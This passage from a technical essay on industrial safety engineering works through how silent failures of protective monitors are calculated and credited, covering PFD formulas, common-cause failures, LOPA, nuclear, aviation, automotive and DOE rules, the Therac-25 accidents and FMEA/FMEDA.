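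P(TIF) overlaps with the (1 − C) term of the previous formula, and an analyst should not count the same failure in both. P(TIF) is a constant probability, so it suits faults present from the start, such as a programming error or a detector in the wrong place. The (1 − C) term is more realistic for wear that the test cannot detect, because it grows as the equipment ages.

Mistakes during testing also add to the PFD, by an amount that does not depend on the test interval. If technicians leave the detector in bypass after 1 test in 200, and only the next test reveals it, the detector is useless for 1 interval in 200, which adds 0.005 to the PFD. More frequent tests would mean more such mistakes, but each would last a shorter time, so the total time in bypass would stay the same.

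### Two monitors and one cause

Many plants install two monitors against the same hazard, so that either can trigger the response alone. Protection then fails only when both are dead. If they fail independently, the chance of this t hours after a test is (λt)², and the average over the interval is:

PFD ≈ (λτ)²/3

For two of our monitors with perfect yearly tests, this gives 1.0×10⁻⁴, a risk reduction of almost 10,000. Squaring the PFD of one monitor would give 0.77×10⁻⁴, which is too low because both monitors are most likely to be dead at the same point in the year, just before the test. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, explain the 3 in terms of downtime. The first hidden failure lasts τ/2 on average, and the second, which tends to come later in the interval, lasts τ/3.

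Independence is the weak point because identical monitors tend to share many possible causes of failure. When a single cause disables several controls, the result is a common-cause failure. Lundteigen distinguishes the root cause from what she calls the coupling factor, which explains why the cause affected more than one device. For example, if a technician misreads a calibration procedure, the misreading is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that the same technician calibrated both detectors the same way on the same afternoon.

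The beta-factor model is the usual way to include this. Analysts assume that a fraction β of each monitor's failures comes from causes that disable both at once, while the remaining 1 − β strikes one monitor at a time. They then treat the shared causes as an imaginary single component on which both monitors depend:

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

With β = 0.1, the first term is 0.8×10⁻⁴ and the second is 8.8×10⁻⁴, for a total PFD of about 9.6×10⁻⁴. The pair reduces the risk by a factor of about 1,000, a tenth of the factor calculated by assuming independent failures. Common causes account for more than 90% of this PFD. The second monitor is still worth having because it cuts the PFD about ninefold, but with this β no second monitor could cut it more than tenfold.

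Adding monitors beyond two makes little difference. Lundteigen compares groups of devices with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, yearly tests and β = 5%. Two devices have a PFD of 2.4×10⁻⁴, and three or four have 2.2×10⁻⁴. Ignoring common causes would give four devices a PFD of 1.2×10⁻⁹, nearly 200,000 times lower. The model somewhat overstates the PFD of large groups because it assumes that every common cause disables all the devices. PDS corrects for this, halving the common-cause term for three devices when any one is enough.

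Common-cause failures are rare, so β is hard to measure. Lundteigen gives a typical range of 1 to 10% and says engineers often choose a value using a checklist. The checklist in IEC 62061, a machinery standard, awards points for features such as separate cable routes, sensors that use different physical principles, and analysis of failures in service. A score of 35 or less gives a β of 10%, and a score above 85 gives 1%. Depending on the score, the calculated PFD for our pair can be as high as 9.6×10⁻⁴ or as low as 1.9×10⁻⁴.

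Some arrangements that look redundant have a β close to 1, such as the three level alarms at Buncefield that shared one gauge.

The calculation for the pair also assumed perfect tests. If the yearly test finds only 70% of failures and the owner replaces both monitors after 15 years, common-cause failures contribute a tenth of 0.046, or 0.0046. The chance that both monitors have failed separately adds about 0.002, because a failure that the test misses can last for years and overlap with a failure of the other monitor. The total is roughly 0.0067, seven times the figure for perfect tests, so the pair reduces the risk by a factor of about 150. An analyst who assumed both independence and perfect tests would have claimed a factor of almost 10,000.

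### When demands come often

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD gives the accident frequency only if demands are rare. King (2013), in *SIL Determination*, illustrates this with a protective function that fails 0.04 times a year and is tested yearly, so its PFD is 0.02. At one demand in ten years, the expected frequency is 0.002 accidents a year. At 100 demands a year, the same multiplication gives two accidents a year, although the function fails only once in 25 years.

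The error comes from what happens after the first accident. If a missed demand causes an explosion, people discover that the monitor is dead and repair it, so each breakdown can cause at most one accident. The analyst then needs the chance that a demand arrives before the next test does. Suppose the monitor fails with u hours left until the test, and demands arrive at random at rate D. The chance of at least one in that time is 1 − e^(−Du). Since u is equally likely to be anything between zero and τ, averaging over it and multiplying by the failure rate gives:

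accident rate = λ[1 − (1 − e^(−Dτ))/(Dτ)]

The term in square brackets is a probability, so the accident rate cannot exceed λ. When Dτ is small, the expression reduces to D × λτ/2, the familiar product of demand rate and PFD. King uses a slightly simpler formula, λ(1 − e^(−Dτ/2)), which agrees with this one to within about 15%.

For our monitor, with λ equal to 0.0175 a year and perfect yearly tests, the two calculations compare as follows.

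| Demands a year | Demand rate × PFD | Accidents a year if the first one exposes the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00088 | 0.00085 |
| 1 | 0.0088 | 0.0064 |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.017 |

At 50 demands a year, the simple product is about 25 times too high. Yearly testing is also almost useless, because 98% of the time a demand arrives before the test and an accident reveals the failure instead. Monthly tests would lower the accident rate only from 0.017 to 0.013 a year, and weekly tests to 0.006. A proof test is valuable if it usually comes before the next demand, so HSE recommends that Dτ be much less than 1.

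Engineers usually describe a monitor with frequent demands by its rate of dangerous failures per hour (PFH) instead of its PFD. IEC 61508 sets the threshold at one demand a year. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee note that IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industry, allows either measure above that threshold and gives no guidance on choosing between them. The first edition of IEC 61508, in 1998, also classed a function as high-demand if it had more than two demands per test interval.

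The choice of calculation affects what a plant must build and how often staff must test it. King describes a drum that collects waste gas before it goes to the flare, where operators expected about 22 demands a year on the pressure protection. Two further relief devices backed it up, each with a 1% chance of failing, and escaping gas had a 20% chance of igniting. To keep ignited releases below one in a million years, the protection could fail dangerously up to 0.05 times a year. With yearly tests, that corresponds to a PFD of 0.025. The low-demand calculation would have required a PFD of 0.0023, about a tenth as high, and therefore a more expensive system.

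Lundteigen and colleagues find equally odd results for test intervals. In their flare example, with 20 demands a year, an analyst using PFD would require 36 proof tests a year, or 359 if the target were ten times stricter. Testing a valve almost daily would probably wear it out. They suggest counting successful responses to real demands as tests, alongside regular proof tests. Redundant systems need more care, since Tveit found that for one such system PFD became increasingly pessimistic as demands grew more frequent, while PFH was too optimistic.

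The cap at λ holds only if someone notices the first miss. Suppose a monitor is meant to stop a factory from discharging toxic waste into a river. If it fails, each missed discharge does harm, but people may not connect the dead fish with the monitor, so the misses continue until the next test. The monitor is out of action for an average of half a year after each failure, which at 50 demands a year means about 25 missed discharges in a row. Failures occur 0.0175 times a year, so the expected number of misses is 0.0175 × 25, or 0.44 a year. In this case, simply multiplying the demand rate by the PFD gives the correct result.

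The missed trains at Fort Totten prompted no repair for five days for much the same reason. An analyst who uses the capped formula therefore assumes that someone will notice the first missed demand and correctly trace it to the monitor.

### What the formulas assume

All of these results depend on a constant failure rate. Lundteigen considers this reasonable for electronics during their useful life. Mechanical parts wear, and their failure rate rises towards the end of their life, so she recommends regularly recalculating λ from plant records. If the rate is rising, an estimate from a monitor's early years will be too low once the monitor is old.

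λτ must also be small. At 0.1 the approximation λτ/2 is about 3% too high, which hardly matters given the uncertainty in λ itself. At 1 it gives 0.5 instead of 0.37, and above 2 it gives a probability greater than 1. This can happen with devices that nobody really tests. For a household carbon monoxide alarm whose owner only presses the button, τ for a sensor failure is the whole time until replacement.

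Repair time and the time the monitor is out of service for testing both have to be negligible. Testing time can become significant when tests are frequent. If each test takes the detector offline for eight hours, one test a year adds 0.0009 to the PFD, but monthly tests add 0.011, which is more than the entire PFD with yearly testing. PDS counts this planned downtime separately because staff know about it and can post a watch or stop the process.

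Finally, every test must leave the monitor as good as new, and demands must occur independently of failures. A fire violates the second condition if it burns through a smoke detector's cable before smoke reaches the detector.

### Why design faults have no failure rate

IEC 61508 requires engineers to calculate the PFD from random hardware failures alone. It covers systematic failures, such as design errors, through requirements on how people specify, build, check and maintain the system. Lundteigen explains that systematic faults cannot always be included in reliability calculations.

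The formulas above use a failure rate, λ, which assumes that a working monitor has some chance of failing in the next hour. But a monitor with a design fault may never have worked in the conditions that matter. It fails every time those conditions arise until engineers correct the design, which removes the fault permanently. Past failures are therefore a poor guide to how often the next version will fail. The test interval is also irrelevant unless the test happens to reproduce those conditions.

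A calculated PFD therefore assumes that the design is sound. Suppose engineers believe there is a 2% chance that an undiscovered design error makes our monitor useless in a real emergency. The probability that it fails on the first demand is then about 0.02 + 0.0088, or 0.029, more than three times the calculated figure. The 2% is doubt about the design, which every copy shares, so if a company installs 50 copies, the error will be in all of them or none, rather than in one.

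Hauge and colleagues find IEC's approach understandable but too optimistic in practice. They report that failure rates predicted for nearly perfect operating conditions are often at least ten times lower than those seen in service, partly because manufacturers leave out failures they attribute to users. If our monitor's true λ were ten times higher, its risk reduction with perfect yearly tests would drop from 114 to about 11, close to the minimum of 10 for any credit under the standard. PDS therefore includes systematic failures that a test can reveal in λ, and puts those that a test cannot reveal in P(TIF). Hauge and colleagues add that IEC 61508 already quantifies some systematic failures through the beta factor.

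Lundteigen gives a further argument for including systematic faults in the statistics. Maintenance staff often fix a fault without finding its underlying cause, so it recurs at seemingly random times. Failure records from real plants contain many such cases, so a λ based on those records already reflects them. In her view, analysts may leave a systematic fault out only if they can justify the claim that it has been completely removed.

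The Norwegian approach gives the more realistic prediction for recurring faults with a long service history. It helps less with a new design, which has no records for estimating P(TIF). Before the Buncefield fire, an engineer could have estimated how often the high-level switch's circuit would fail, but could not have calculated the effect of the lever without first understanding what its lower position did.

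## When a hazard analysis may credit a monitor

An analyst can calculate an acceptably low PFD for a monitor that nobody should rely on, because the calculation covers only the faults that someone has thought of. Industries that depend on monitors therefore limit when and how much a hazard analysis may credit one, and specify what staff must do to keep that credit.

Process plants, nuclear power stations, airliners, cars and the US Department of Energy's nuclear sites all have rules for when a hazard analysis may credit a monitor. Some rules require the analyst to assume that the monitor has already failed silently, while others let the analyst assign a probability to silent failure, provided that someone limits how long the failure can last.

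### Layers of protection in process plants

Chemical and oil companies commonly use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how much credit to give a monitor. A team picks an event that could start an accident, such as a control valve closing by mistake, and estimates how often it happens. The team then multiplies this frequency by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each layer of protection that could stop the accident. In Lundteigen's example, a tank's existing layers would let through one dangerous overpressure every 833 years, but the limit is one every 10,000 years. Adding a shutdown function with a PFD of 0.05 makes the interval 20 times as long, about 16,667 years, which meets the limit.

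Every extra layer lowers the calculated risk, but multiplying the layers' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) is correct only if they fail independently. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, therefore includes guidance on which layers an analysis may credit. A layer must be specific, meaning that its purpose is to prevent or limit the particular accident being analyzed. It must be independent of the event that started the accident and of the other layers. It must be dependable enough to cut the risk at least tenfold, which normally means a PFD of 0.1 or less. It must also be auditable, so that staff can test it and show that it still works.

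At Buncefield, the three level alarms would have failed the independence test, and the high-level switch would have failed the dependability test because it was often inoperable.

The consultancy Primatech lists seven attributes that the Center for Chemical Process Safety, the American body that developed LOPA, has proposed for a creditable layer. They include control over who can alter the layer and a procedure for managing changes to it. The layer must also work in real service conditions and in every operating mode in which the accident could happen, and it must act in time even if other layers have failed.

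LOPA uses deliberately coarse numbers. In AIChE's table of protection layers, published PFDs for a relief valve range from 0.1 to 0.00001. Its recommended screening value is 0.01, assuming adequate design, inspection and maintenance. The ordinary control system, which runs the process from minute to minute, gets a PFD of 0.1 at best. Lundteigen's reason is that nobody can argue it is more reliable than the least reliable system the safety standard accepts. If the control system caused the problem, its PFD is 1 and it gets no credit.

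A company that wants more than a tenfold reduction from an electronic monitor has to build and maintain it to a safety integrity level (SIL). The standard has four levels, which Green and Bell set out for functions with infrequent demands:

| Level | PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
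| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A low PFD is not enough to claim a safety integrity level. According to Lundteigen, engineers must also provide enough redundant hardware to tolerate faults, and avoid and correct systematic faults, which the PFD may leave out. Once the monitor is in service, staff must record its failures, adjust the test interval if necessary, and arrange other protection whenever it is unavailable.

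A monitor can also stop meeting its SIL even if the equipment is unchanged, because its PFD depends on the test interval. In an example from Green and Bell, equipment that meets SIL 2 with yearly tests meets only SIL 1 if staff test it every two years.

### Alarms that depend on a person

After the Buncefield fire, a joint group of British regulators, companies and trade unions wrote detailed rules for crediting alarms. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) divides an alarm function into a sensor, a device that announces the alarm, an operator and the equipment the operator uses to make the situation safe. If any of these also belongs to another protection layer, or helped to start the accident, a simple LOPA should leave the alarm out. An analyst who wants partial credit has to justify it with a more detailed model of the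 actual arrangement.

The operator has to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out while the accident can still be prevented. In one of the group's examples, a tank fills at 1,200 cubic metres an hour. If stopping the flow takes five minutes from the alarm, another 100 cubic metres enter the tank and raise the level by 20 centimetres, so the alarm has to sound at least 20 centimetres below the automatic trip level. The group advises teams to allow for inexperienced operators and for experienced ones who have never seen this alarm, since it may never have sounded on a well-run site.

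Even a complete and independent alarm gets a PFD no lower than 0.1 unless the company builds it to the safety standard and has a specialist assess the human part. The group also accepts the view that no function that includes an operator's response can be credited with SIL 2 or higher.

The same guidance covers people who check other people's work. The analyst may credit a checker only after explaining in writing why the checker would succeed where the first person failed. Two people with the same training who read the same misleading label may well make the same mistake. An analyst who is in doubt should claim no credit for the check.

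### Nuclear power and failures that tests cannot reveal

The nuclear industry's basic rule is the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to still do its job when any one of its components has failed. The rule assumes a failure instead of starting from its probability. The American engineering body IEEE sets out the criterion in standard 603 and explains how to apply it in standard 379. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, conditionally endorsed a trial version of standard 379 in 1973.

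A system designed to tolerate one failure may still fail if others are already present but undetected. Standard 603 therefore requires the system to work despite any single detectable failure together with all "identifiable but nondetectable" failures. A failure is nondetectable if periodic tests cannot find it and no alarm or odd reading would reveal it. Designers should preferably change the equipment or the test so that staff can detect the failure. Otherwise, they must assume that it has already occurred when they analyse each single failure. An annex to standard 379 gives examples of nondetectable failures (IEEE, 2014).

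Suppose either of two identical gas detectors can shut down a process, but technicians test them through a port that bypasses any dirt blocking the main openings. An analyst who has identified this fault must assume that both detectors are blocked, so the pair fails the criterion even before a single failure is added. A third identical detector would not help. If technicians instead release the test gas outside the housing, they can detect the blockage, and the pair passes because if one detector fails, the other will still respond.

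A failure that no test reveals can happen at any time in the plant's life and then persists, so assuming the worst is less pessimistic than it may seem. At a rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, such a failure has about a 50% chance of occurring within 40 years.

Probability has a limited role under the criterion. IEEE's *Correction Sheet* (1995) for standard 603 confirms that designers may use a probabilistic assessment to rule out failures that are not credible. They must also do one if there is reason to think a design could meet the criterion and still be too unreliable. For instance, a system can tolerate any single failure and still have parts that fail so often that two are frequently out of action together.

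The criterion also does not fully cover common-cause failures. The NRC addresses these partly through defence in depth (several successive layers of protection) and diversity (equipment that works in different ways).

### Aircraft that are one failure away from disaster

Aviation regulators call a silent failure latent. A latent failure is significant if it would have a hazardous or catastrophic result when combined with one or more other specific failures or events. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised rule 25.1309 for large aircraft, explains that the previous American rules allowed the agency to certify an aircraft in which a latent failure and one other failure could cause an accident. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical and minimise how long the remaining ones can last.

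The rule is stricter where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show that adding further fault tolerance is impractical, and must satisfy two numerical conditions:

- Once a latent failure has occurred, the chance that active failures will complete the catastrophe must be "remote", which official guidance puts at about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less.
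- For each active failure, the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with it must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

European rules have contained the 1 in 1,000 limit since 2020, and the FAA aligned its own text with them.

These conditions add to the older requirement that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable", conventionally about one in a billion per flight hour. Suppose an aircraft's main device fails once in a billion hours, and its backup has a 50% chance of being dead because nobody inspects it. The pair fails once in two billion hours, which meets the older requirement. But half the fleet is flying with only one working device, which the 1 in 1,000 limit does not allow.

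Now suppose that the backup has only a 1 in 10 million chance of being dead, but the main device fails once in 1,000 hours. The average risk is even lower, at 1 in 10 billion per hour. On the rare aircraft with a dead backup, however, a catastrophe is likely within a few thousand hours. The first condition rules out this design because it limits the risk on that aircraft, whatever the average for the fleet. A design exactly at both limits would still have a combined risk of 1 in 100 million per hour, which is ten times too high.

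To meet the 1 in 1,000 limit, a backup with 2×10⁻⁶ silent failures per hour needs an inspection at least every 500 flight hours, if the manufacturer counts the probability at the end of the inspection interval. An industrial monitor with the same failure rate and a yearly test would reach 17 times the limit by the end of the year. Manufacturers must include any inspections needed to prevent dangerous combinations of failures in the aircraft's maintenance limitations, which airlines must follow.

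The FAA originally proposed applying the 1 in 1,000 limit to every significant latent failure that a manufacturer could not practically eliminate. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would include failures that are dangerous only in combination with three or more others. The FAA dropped the general requirement and instead put the limit in its guidance, as one way for a manufacturer to show that it has minimised a latent failure.

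At Garmin's request, the FAA also added an exemption. A manufacturer does not have to eliminate a latent failure, or shorten the time it can stay hidden, if the system meets the rule's main targets for catastrophic and hazardous failures even when the analysis assumes that the latent failure has already occurred. The FAA describes this assumption as setting the failure's probability to 1 and considers it conservative. The European rule has no such exemption.

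The 1 in 1,000 limit might not have applied to the failed take-off warning on Northwest 255, even if it had existed in 1987. The limit covers pairs of failures. In that accident the warning failed and the crew forgot to set the flaps, but the FAA's draft guidance did not count human errors as failures.

### Road vehicles and the latent-fault metric

Car owners do not carry out proof tests, and a mechanic may see the car once a year or less. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, therefore relies mostly on the car's own electronics to detect faults. It treats a fault as latent if it is dangerous only in combination with another fault and neither an automatic safety mechanism nor the driver detects it within a set time.

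The standard's latent-fault metric is the share of faults that are not latent, weighted by how often they occur. The calculation first removes faults that could violate a safety requirement on their own, because a separate metric covers them:

latent-fault metric = 1 − latent fault rate / (total fault rate − rate of faults dangerous on their own)

The target depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D according to how severe the hazard is, how often people are exposed to it, and how easily the driver can control it. The standard gives targets of 60% for ASIL B, 80% for C and 90% for D.

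Suppose a steering controller has 1,000 faults per billion hours, of which ten are dangerous on their own and 150 are latent. The metric is 1 − 150/990, or about 85%, which is enough for ASIL C but not D. Adding a self-test that runs whenever the car starts and reveals 100 of the latent faults raises the metric to about 95%.

A percentage can also improve without making the car safer, because harmless faults count towards the total. If the controller gained another 1,000 harmless faults per billion hours, its original metric would rise to 92%, with as many latent faults as before. The standard partly guards against this with a separate assessment of how often random hardware failures will violate each safety goal.

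### Credited controls at US Department of Energy sites

The US Department of Energy owns laboratories, weapons plants and waste sites where contractors handle nuclear material. Under its nuclear safety rule, 10 CFR Part 830, contractors must analyse the hazards and obtain the department's approval. Analysts normally estimate the consequences of an accident without any controls, then choose the controls the safety case will depend on, which are called credited controls.

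The contractor protects the most important safety controls with technical safety requirements, which are binding operating rules. A limiting condition for operation sets the lowest equipment performance that can support safe operation. A surveillance requirement specifies the tests, calibrations or inspections that confirm this performance. For example, if an analysis credits an alarm for loss of ventilation in a tank that produces hydrogen, the rules might require staff to test the alarm monthly and to stop adding waste to the tank if the alarm fails.

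The department approved the facility on the basis that these controls work, so the contractor has to keep checking that they do. If the contractor learns that the analysis itself may be inadequate, it must put the facility into a safe condition and tell the department.

Tying credit to testing could have exposed the error about the MD-80's fail light, because anyone testing the light's credited function would have cut power to the take-off warning and seen that the light stayed off.

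| Field | How the analysis treats silent failure | What supports the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Process plants | Gives it a probability, with no credit if the PFD is above 0.1 | Independence, audits and proof tests |
| Nuclear power | Assumes identifiable failures that tests cannot reveal | Redundancy, or a better design or test |
| Large aircraft | Limits its probability in dangerous pairs, or assumes it has occurred | Mandatory inspections |
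| Road vehicles | Limits the share of faults that can stay hidden | Automatic self-tests |
| US Department of Energy sites | Relies on the control while it meets its operating limits | Surveillance and restrictions on operation |

### Assuming the failure or limiting its duration

Suppose a hazard would occur once in 10 years without protection, and the company will accept one event in 1,000 years. A monitor with a PFD of 0.0088 and a yearly test reduces the frequency to once in about 1,140 years, which just meets the target. An analyst who accounts for silent failure as a probability can therefore accept this single monitor.

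That is cheap to build, but the company then has to test the monitor every year for as long as the plant runs, and keep checking that its failure rate is right. If a busy maintenance department starts testing every two years, the estimate worsens to one event in about 570 years. The plant then no longer meets its own limit, with no visible change in the control room.

An analyst who assumes that the monitor doesn't work has to get the whole hundredfold reduction elsewhere, perhaps from a stronger vessel or a relief valve. This costs more at the start, and the extra equipment needs maintenance and may cause false trips, but the conclusion doesn't depend on anyone testing the monitor.

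Engineers can reasonably assign a probability to a monitor's failure if they have a credible failure rate, a test can reveal the failure, and someone is certain to carry out the test and act on the result. Otherwise, the probability is mostly a guess, and it is better to assume the monitor has failed. HSE gives the example of powder canisters that suppress explosions, which staff cannot test without destroying them. A company could set off a sample from the same batch to estimate a failure rate, but it would still not know whether any installed canister works.

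The severity of the accident matters too. Even when the average risk across a fleet is low, passengers on an aircraft whose backup has failed face a higher risk. Aviation safety engineers therefore limit how long a latent failure can last and also assess what would happen once it has occurred.

A hazard analysis can assume a particular monitor failure only if somebody has identified it. Assuming the loss of the whole monitor is safer because it covers every cause, including design errors nobody has found. The hazard analysis of the Therac-25 should have treated its software this way.

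### Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

Lundteigen recalls that when programmable controllers began to replace electrical relays in the 1980s, many safety professionals doubted that the new controllers were suitable for safety functions. One objection was that a software fault could stay hidden for a long time, until particular operating conditions triggered it.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, the machine used a far stronger electron beam and placed a metal target in its path. Without the target, that beam would give the patient a massive overdose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware interlocks to prevent this. AECL did not duplicate them in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

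*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the safety analysis that AECL carried out in March 1983. The analysis was a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and explicitly excluded any that remained. They included computer failures, but attributed them to faulty hardware and to random errors caused by radiation or electrical noise. They assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy, with no apparent justification.

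Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died from their injuries. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a microswitch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It changed the design and claimed the machine was now at least five orders of magnitude safer, but the overdoses continued.

In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software did not fully register a change made within about eight seconds, so the machine delivered the wrong beam. The radiation was so intense that it saturated the chambers that were there to measure it, and they gave a low reading. The screen showed 6 units delivered out of 202, and the operator pressed the key to continue.

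A different fault caused the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software was supposed to check the position of equipment in the beam's path, but it skipped the check whenever a counter was at zero. The counter could only go up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. A technician could have tested this interlock many times without seeing it fail.

The Therac-20's software also contained the Tyler fault. On that machine the fault blew fuses, a nuisance, but the hardware interlocks prevented overdoses. AECL's good record with the Therac-20 was therefore partly evidence that the interlocks worked, and AECL had left those interlocks out of the Therac-25.

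If the analysts had assumed that the software interlocks had failed, their fault tree would have shown that a single wrong command could cause an overdose and that only separate hardware would prevent it. Under current LOPA practice, they could not have claimed a PFD below 0.1 for the software unless it was built to a safety standard. AECL eventually added independent hardware that could shut off the beam.

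### Installing a monitor without crediting it

Strict rules might discourage companies from installing useful monitors. A monitor that catches 80% of dangerous conditions has a PFD of 0.2, which does not meet the usual threshold for credit in LOPA. It would still prevent four out of five accidents, but a manager may be reluctant to pay for a monitor that does not improve the official risk figure.

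The rules still allow people to install a monitor that earns no credit. The Process Safety Leadership Group recommends claiming no credit for an incomplete alarm, but the alarm can stay in place. The FAA rule requires equipment to perform as intended if the aircraft needs it for certification or operation, or if its malfunction would reduce safety. Other equipment only has to avoid making the aircraft less safe. Declining credit can also reduce a manufacturer's work, because the manufacturer does not have to eliminate a latent failure or shorten its duration if the aircraft meets the main safety targets without the failed function.

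The objection is more convincing when money is short. Suppose a hazard has a frequency of 0.004 a year and the company's limit is 0.001. The monitor with a PFD of 0.2 would reduce the frequency to 0.0008, but an analyst who is not allowed to credit it has to recommend another layer. If the company adds a layer with a PFD of 0.1 and keeps the monitor, the frequency falls to 0.00008, provided that the two are independent. If it scraps the monitor to pay for the new layer, the frequency is 0.0004. That is still half the frequency with the monitor alone, and the estimate doesn't rely on a device that nobody has shown to be reliable.

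An uncredited monitor can also do harm if people rely on it. The Process Safety Leadership Group warns that people may take less care when they know a colleague will check their work. Similarly, operators who fill a tank until the high-level trip stops the flow are using a last safeguard as a routine control. The hazard will then occur more often than the analysis assumes, even if the analysis gives the trip no credit. A company that installs an uncredited monitor therefore has to make sure that people work as carefully as they would without it.

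A hazard analysis may be able to credit the monitor later. In an example from Green and Bell, 750 identical devices run for ten years in the same conditions and have 14 dangerous failures, a rate of about 2.1×10⁻⁷ per hour. Even if all these failures were silent, a yearly test that revealed every one would give a PFD of about 0.001. A company with only one such device would probably see no failures in ten years, and could conclude much less from its record.

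## How to write silent failures into the hazard record

A monitor keeps its credit only while certain conditions hold, such as staff testing it on time and not leaving it in bypass. The hazard record should list these conditions. For a petrol tank that might overflow, the controls column might read "high-level switch, self-diagnostics, annual test". That entry describes only one layer of protection, though a reader could easily count three. The switch can stop the flow if the petrol rises too far, but the diagnostics and the test can only show staff that the switch has failed.

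### Separate entries for the monitor and its test

The switch is the credited control, and a stuck output is one of its failure modes. The annual test is a further control that acts on this failure mode and has no effect on the petrol.

Bow-tie diagrams show the difference. The unwanted event is in the middle, with causes on the left, consequences on the right, and barriers on the pathways between them. Under the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) glossary, a barrier must meet much the same conditions as a creditable layer of protection and be able to prevent the event or limit its consequences on its own. Primatech's *How to Perform Bow Tie Analysis* defines a degradation factor as a situation, condition, defect or error that defeats a barrier or makes it less effective. A degradation control helps prevent this, and analysts draw it on a side branch leading to the barrier. Primatech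 keeps these controls off the main pathways because they may not qualify as barriers, but each one still needs a clear owner and must be auditable.

Listing the test as a separate layer would also count it twice, because the formula λτ/2 already includes the test interval τ. For the monitor in the earlier calculations, a perfect yearly test gives a PFD of 0.0088. An analyst who credited the test with a further tenfold reduction would claim a PFD of 0.00088, even though the test added no further protection.

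The test still needs its own entry, because it can fail silently too. At Fort Totten the routine test could not reveal the fault, and at Buncefield a test could leave the switch disabled. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) similarly point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that engineers who add a fire suppression system to an electronics bay must then consider the hazards of that system failing.

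Analysts could in principle add a check on the test, then a check on that check, and so on forever, but they can reasonably stop once ordinary work would quickly expose the next failure. For example, a control room might display every active bypass so that the next shift can see a forgotten one. The display could also fail, but technicians apply a bypass at every test and can see whether it appears.

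### How FMEA handles a monitor

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a common way to find the failure modes that belong in the record. Analysts work from the bottom up, asking how each component could fail and tracing the consequences through the system. NASA summarises the widely used procedure from the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1629A*, and the tank can illustrate it.

The analysts first define the system, which here includes the switch, the controller that receives its signal, the inlet valve and the wiring. They draw a diagram of what each part does for the others. Then they list every way a part or a connection between parts could fail. For example, the switch's output could stick, a wire could break, or the valve could close too slowly.

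Next, analysts work out the effects of each failure, which the military standard separates into the local effect, the effect at the next higher level and the end effect. If the switch's output sticks, the local effect is that it keeps signalling a safe level. At the next level, the controller never orders the valve to close. On an ordinary day there is no end effect, but an analyst who writes "no effect" removes the silent failure from the analysis. To prevent this, the procedure requires analysts to rate each failure by its worst potential consequence, which for a monitor means assuming that a demand arrives while the monitor is not working.

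Finally, for each failure, the analysts identify how anyone would detect it and what would compensate for it. If only the yearly test would detect the failure, it can remain silent for up to a year.

Control Global's *SIS* (2018), an article on testing safety systems, recommends that plants analyse the whole protective function. A manufacturer's figures do not cover local conditions such as blocked pipes, corrosion or a valve that sticks in that plant's liquid. The article also recommends checking the test procedure for steps where mistakes are likely, and walking through it with the technicians who will use it.

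### Sorting failure rates with FMEDA

A failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA) extends an ordinary FMEA by giving each failure mode a rate and recording whether the device's automatic diagnostics would find the failure.

*Failure Modes, Effects and Diagnostic Analysis* (Motto, 2023) applies the method to the Rosemount 2120, a level switch with a vibrating fork. The fork vibrates more slowly when liquid reaches it, and the electronics then turn the output off. "Off" is the alarm state, so a loss of power looks like a high level and stops the flow.

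A dangerous failure of this switch leaves the output on, or turns it off too slowly, when the liquid reaches the switch. The failure counts as detected only if the diagnostics respond by turning the output off. The switch also has a fault light, but Motto does not count a fault as detected if the light is the only sign of it. Nobody may look at the light for weeks if the switch is in a remote part of a tank farm.

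The manufacturer sells the switch with four kinds of output. The table gives failures per billion hours.

| Output | Safe | Dangerous, detected | Dangerous, undetected | Undetected faults in the diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAMUR current signal | 118 | 131 | 24 | 4 |
| 8/16 mA current signal | 136 | 152 | 29 | 70 |
| Transistor | 241 | 130 | 41 | 3 |
| Relay | 131 | 130 | 102 | 8 |

All four versions sense the liquid in the same way, but the relay version has more than four times as many silent failures as the NAMUR version. An analyst therefore needs to know the version, which a record that names only "Rosemount 2120" leaves out.

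Detecting some failures also depends on other equipment. A NAMUR switch signals "on" with a current above 2.2 milliamps, and certain faults push the current above 8 milliamps. The controller recognises this as a fault only if someone has programmed it to. Otherwise it reads the current as "on", and the rate of silent failures rises from 24 to 33.

The last column covers faults in the diagnostics themselves. These faults do not stop the switch from working, but they prevent it from reporting some later fault. Motto says that if a calculation leaves them out, analysts must classify them as dangerous and undetected. For the 8/16 mA version, that would raise the dangerous undetected rate from 29 to 99.

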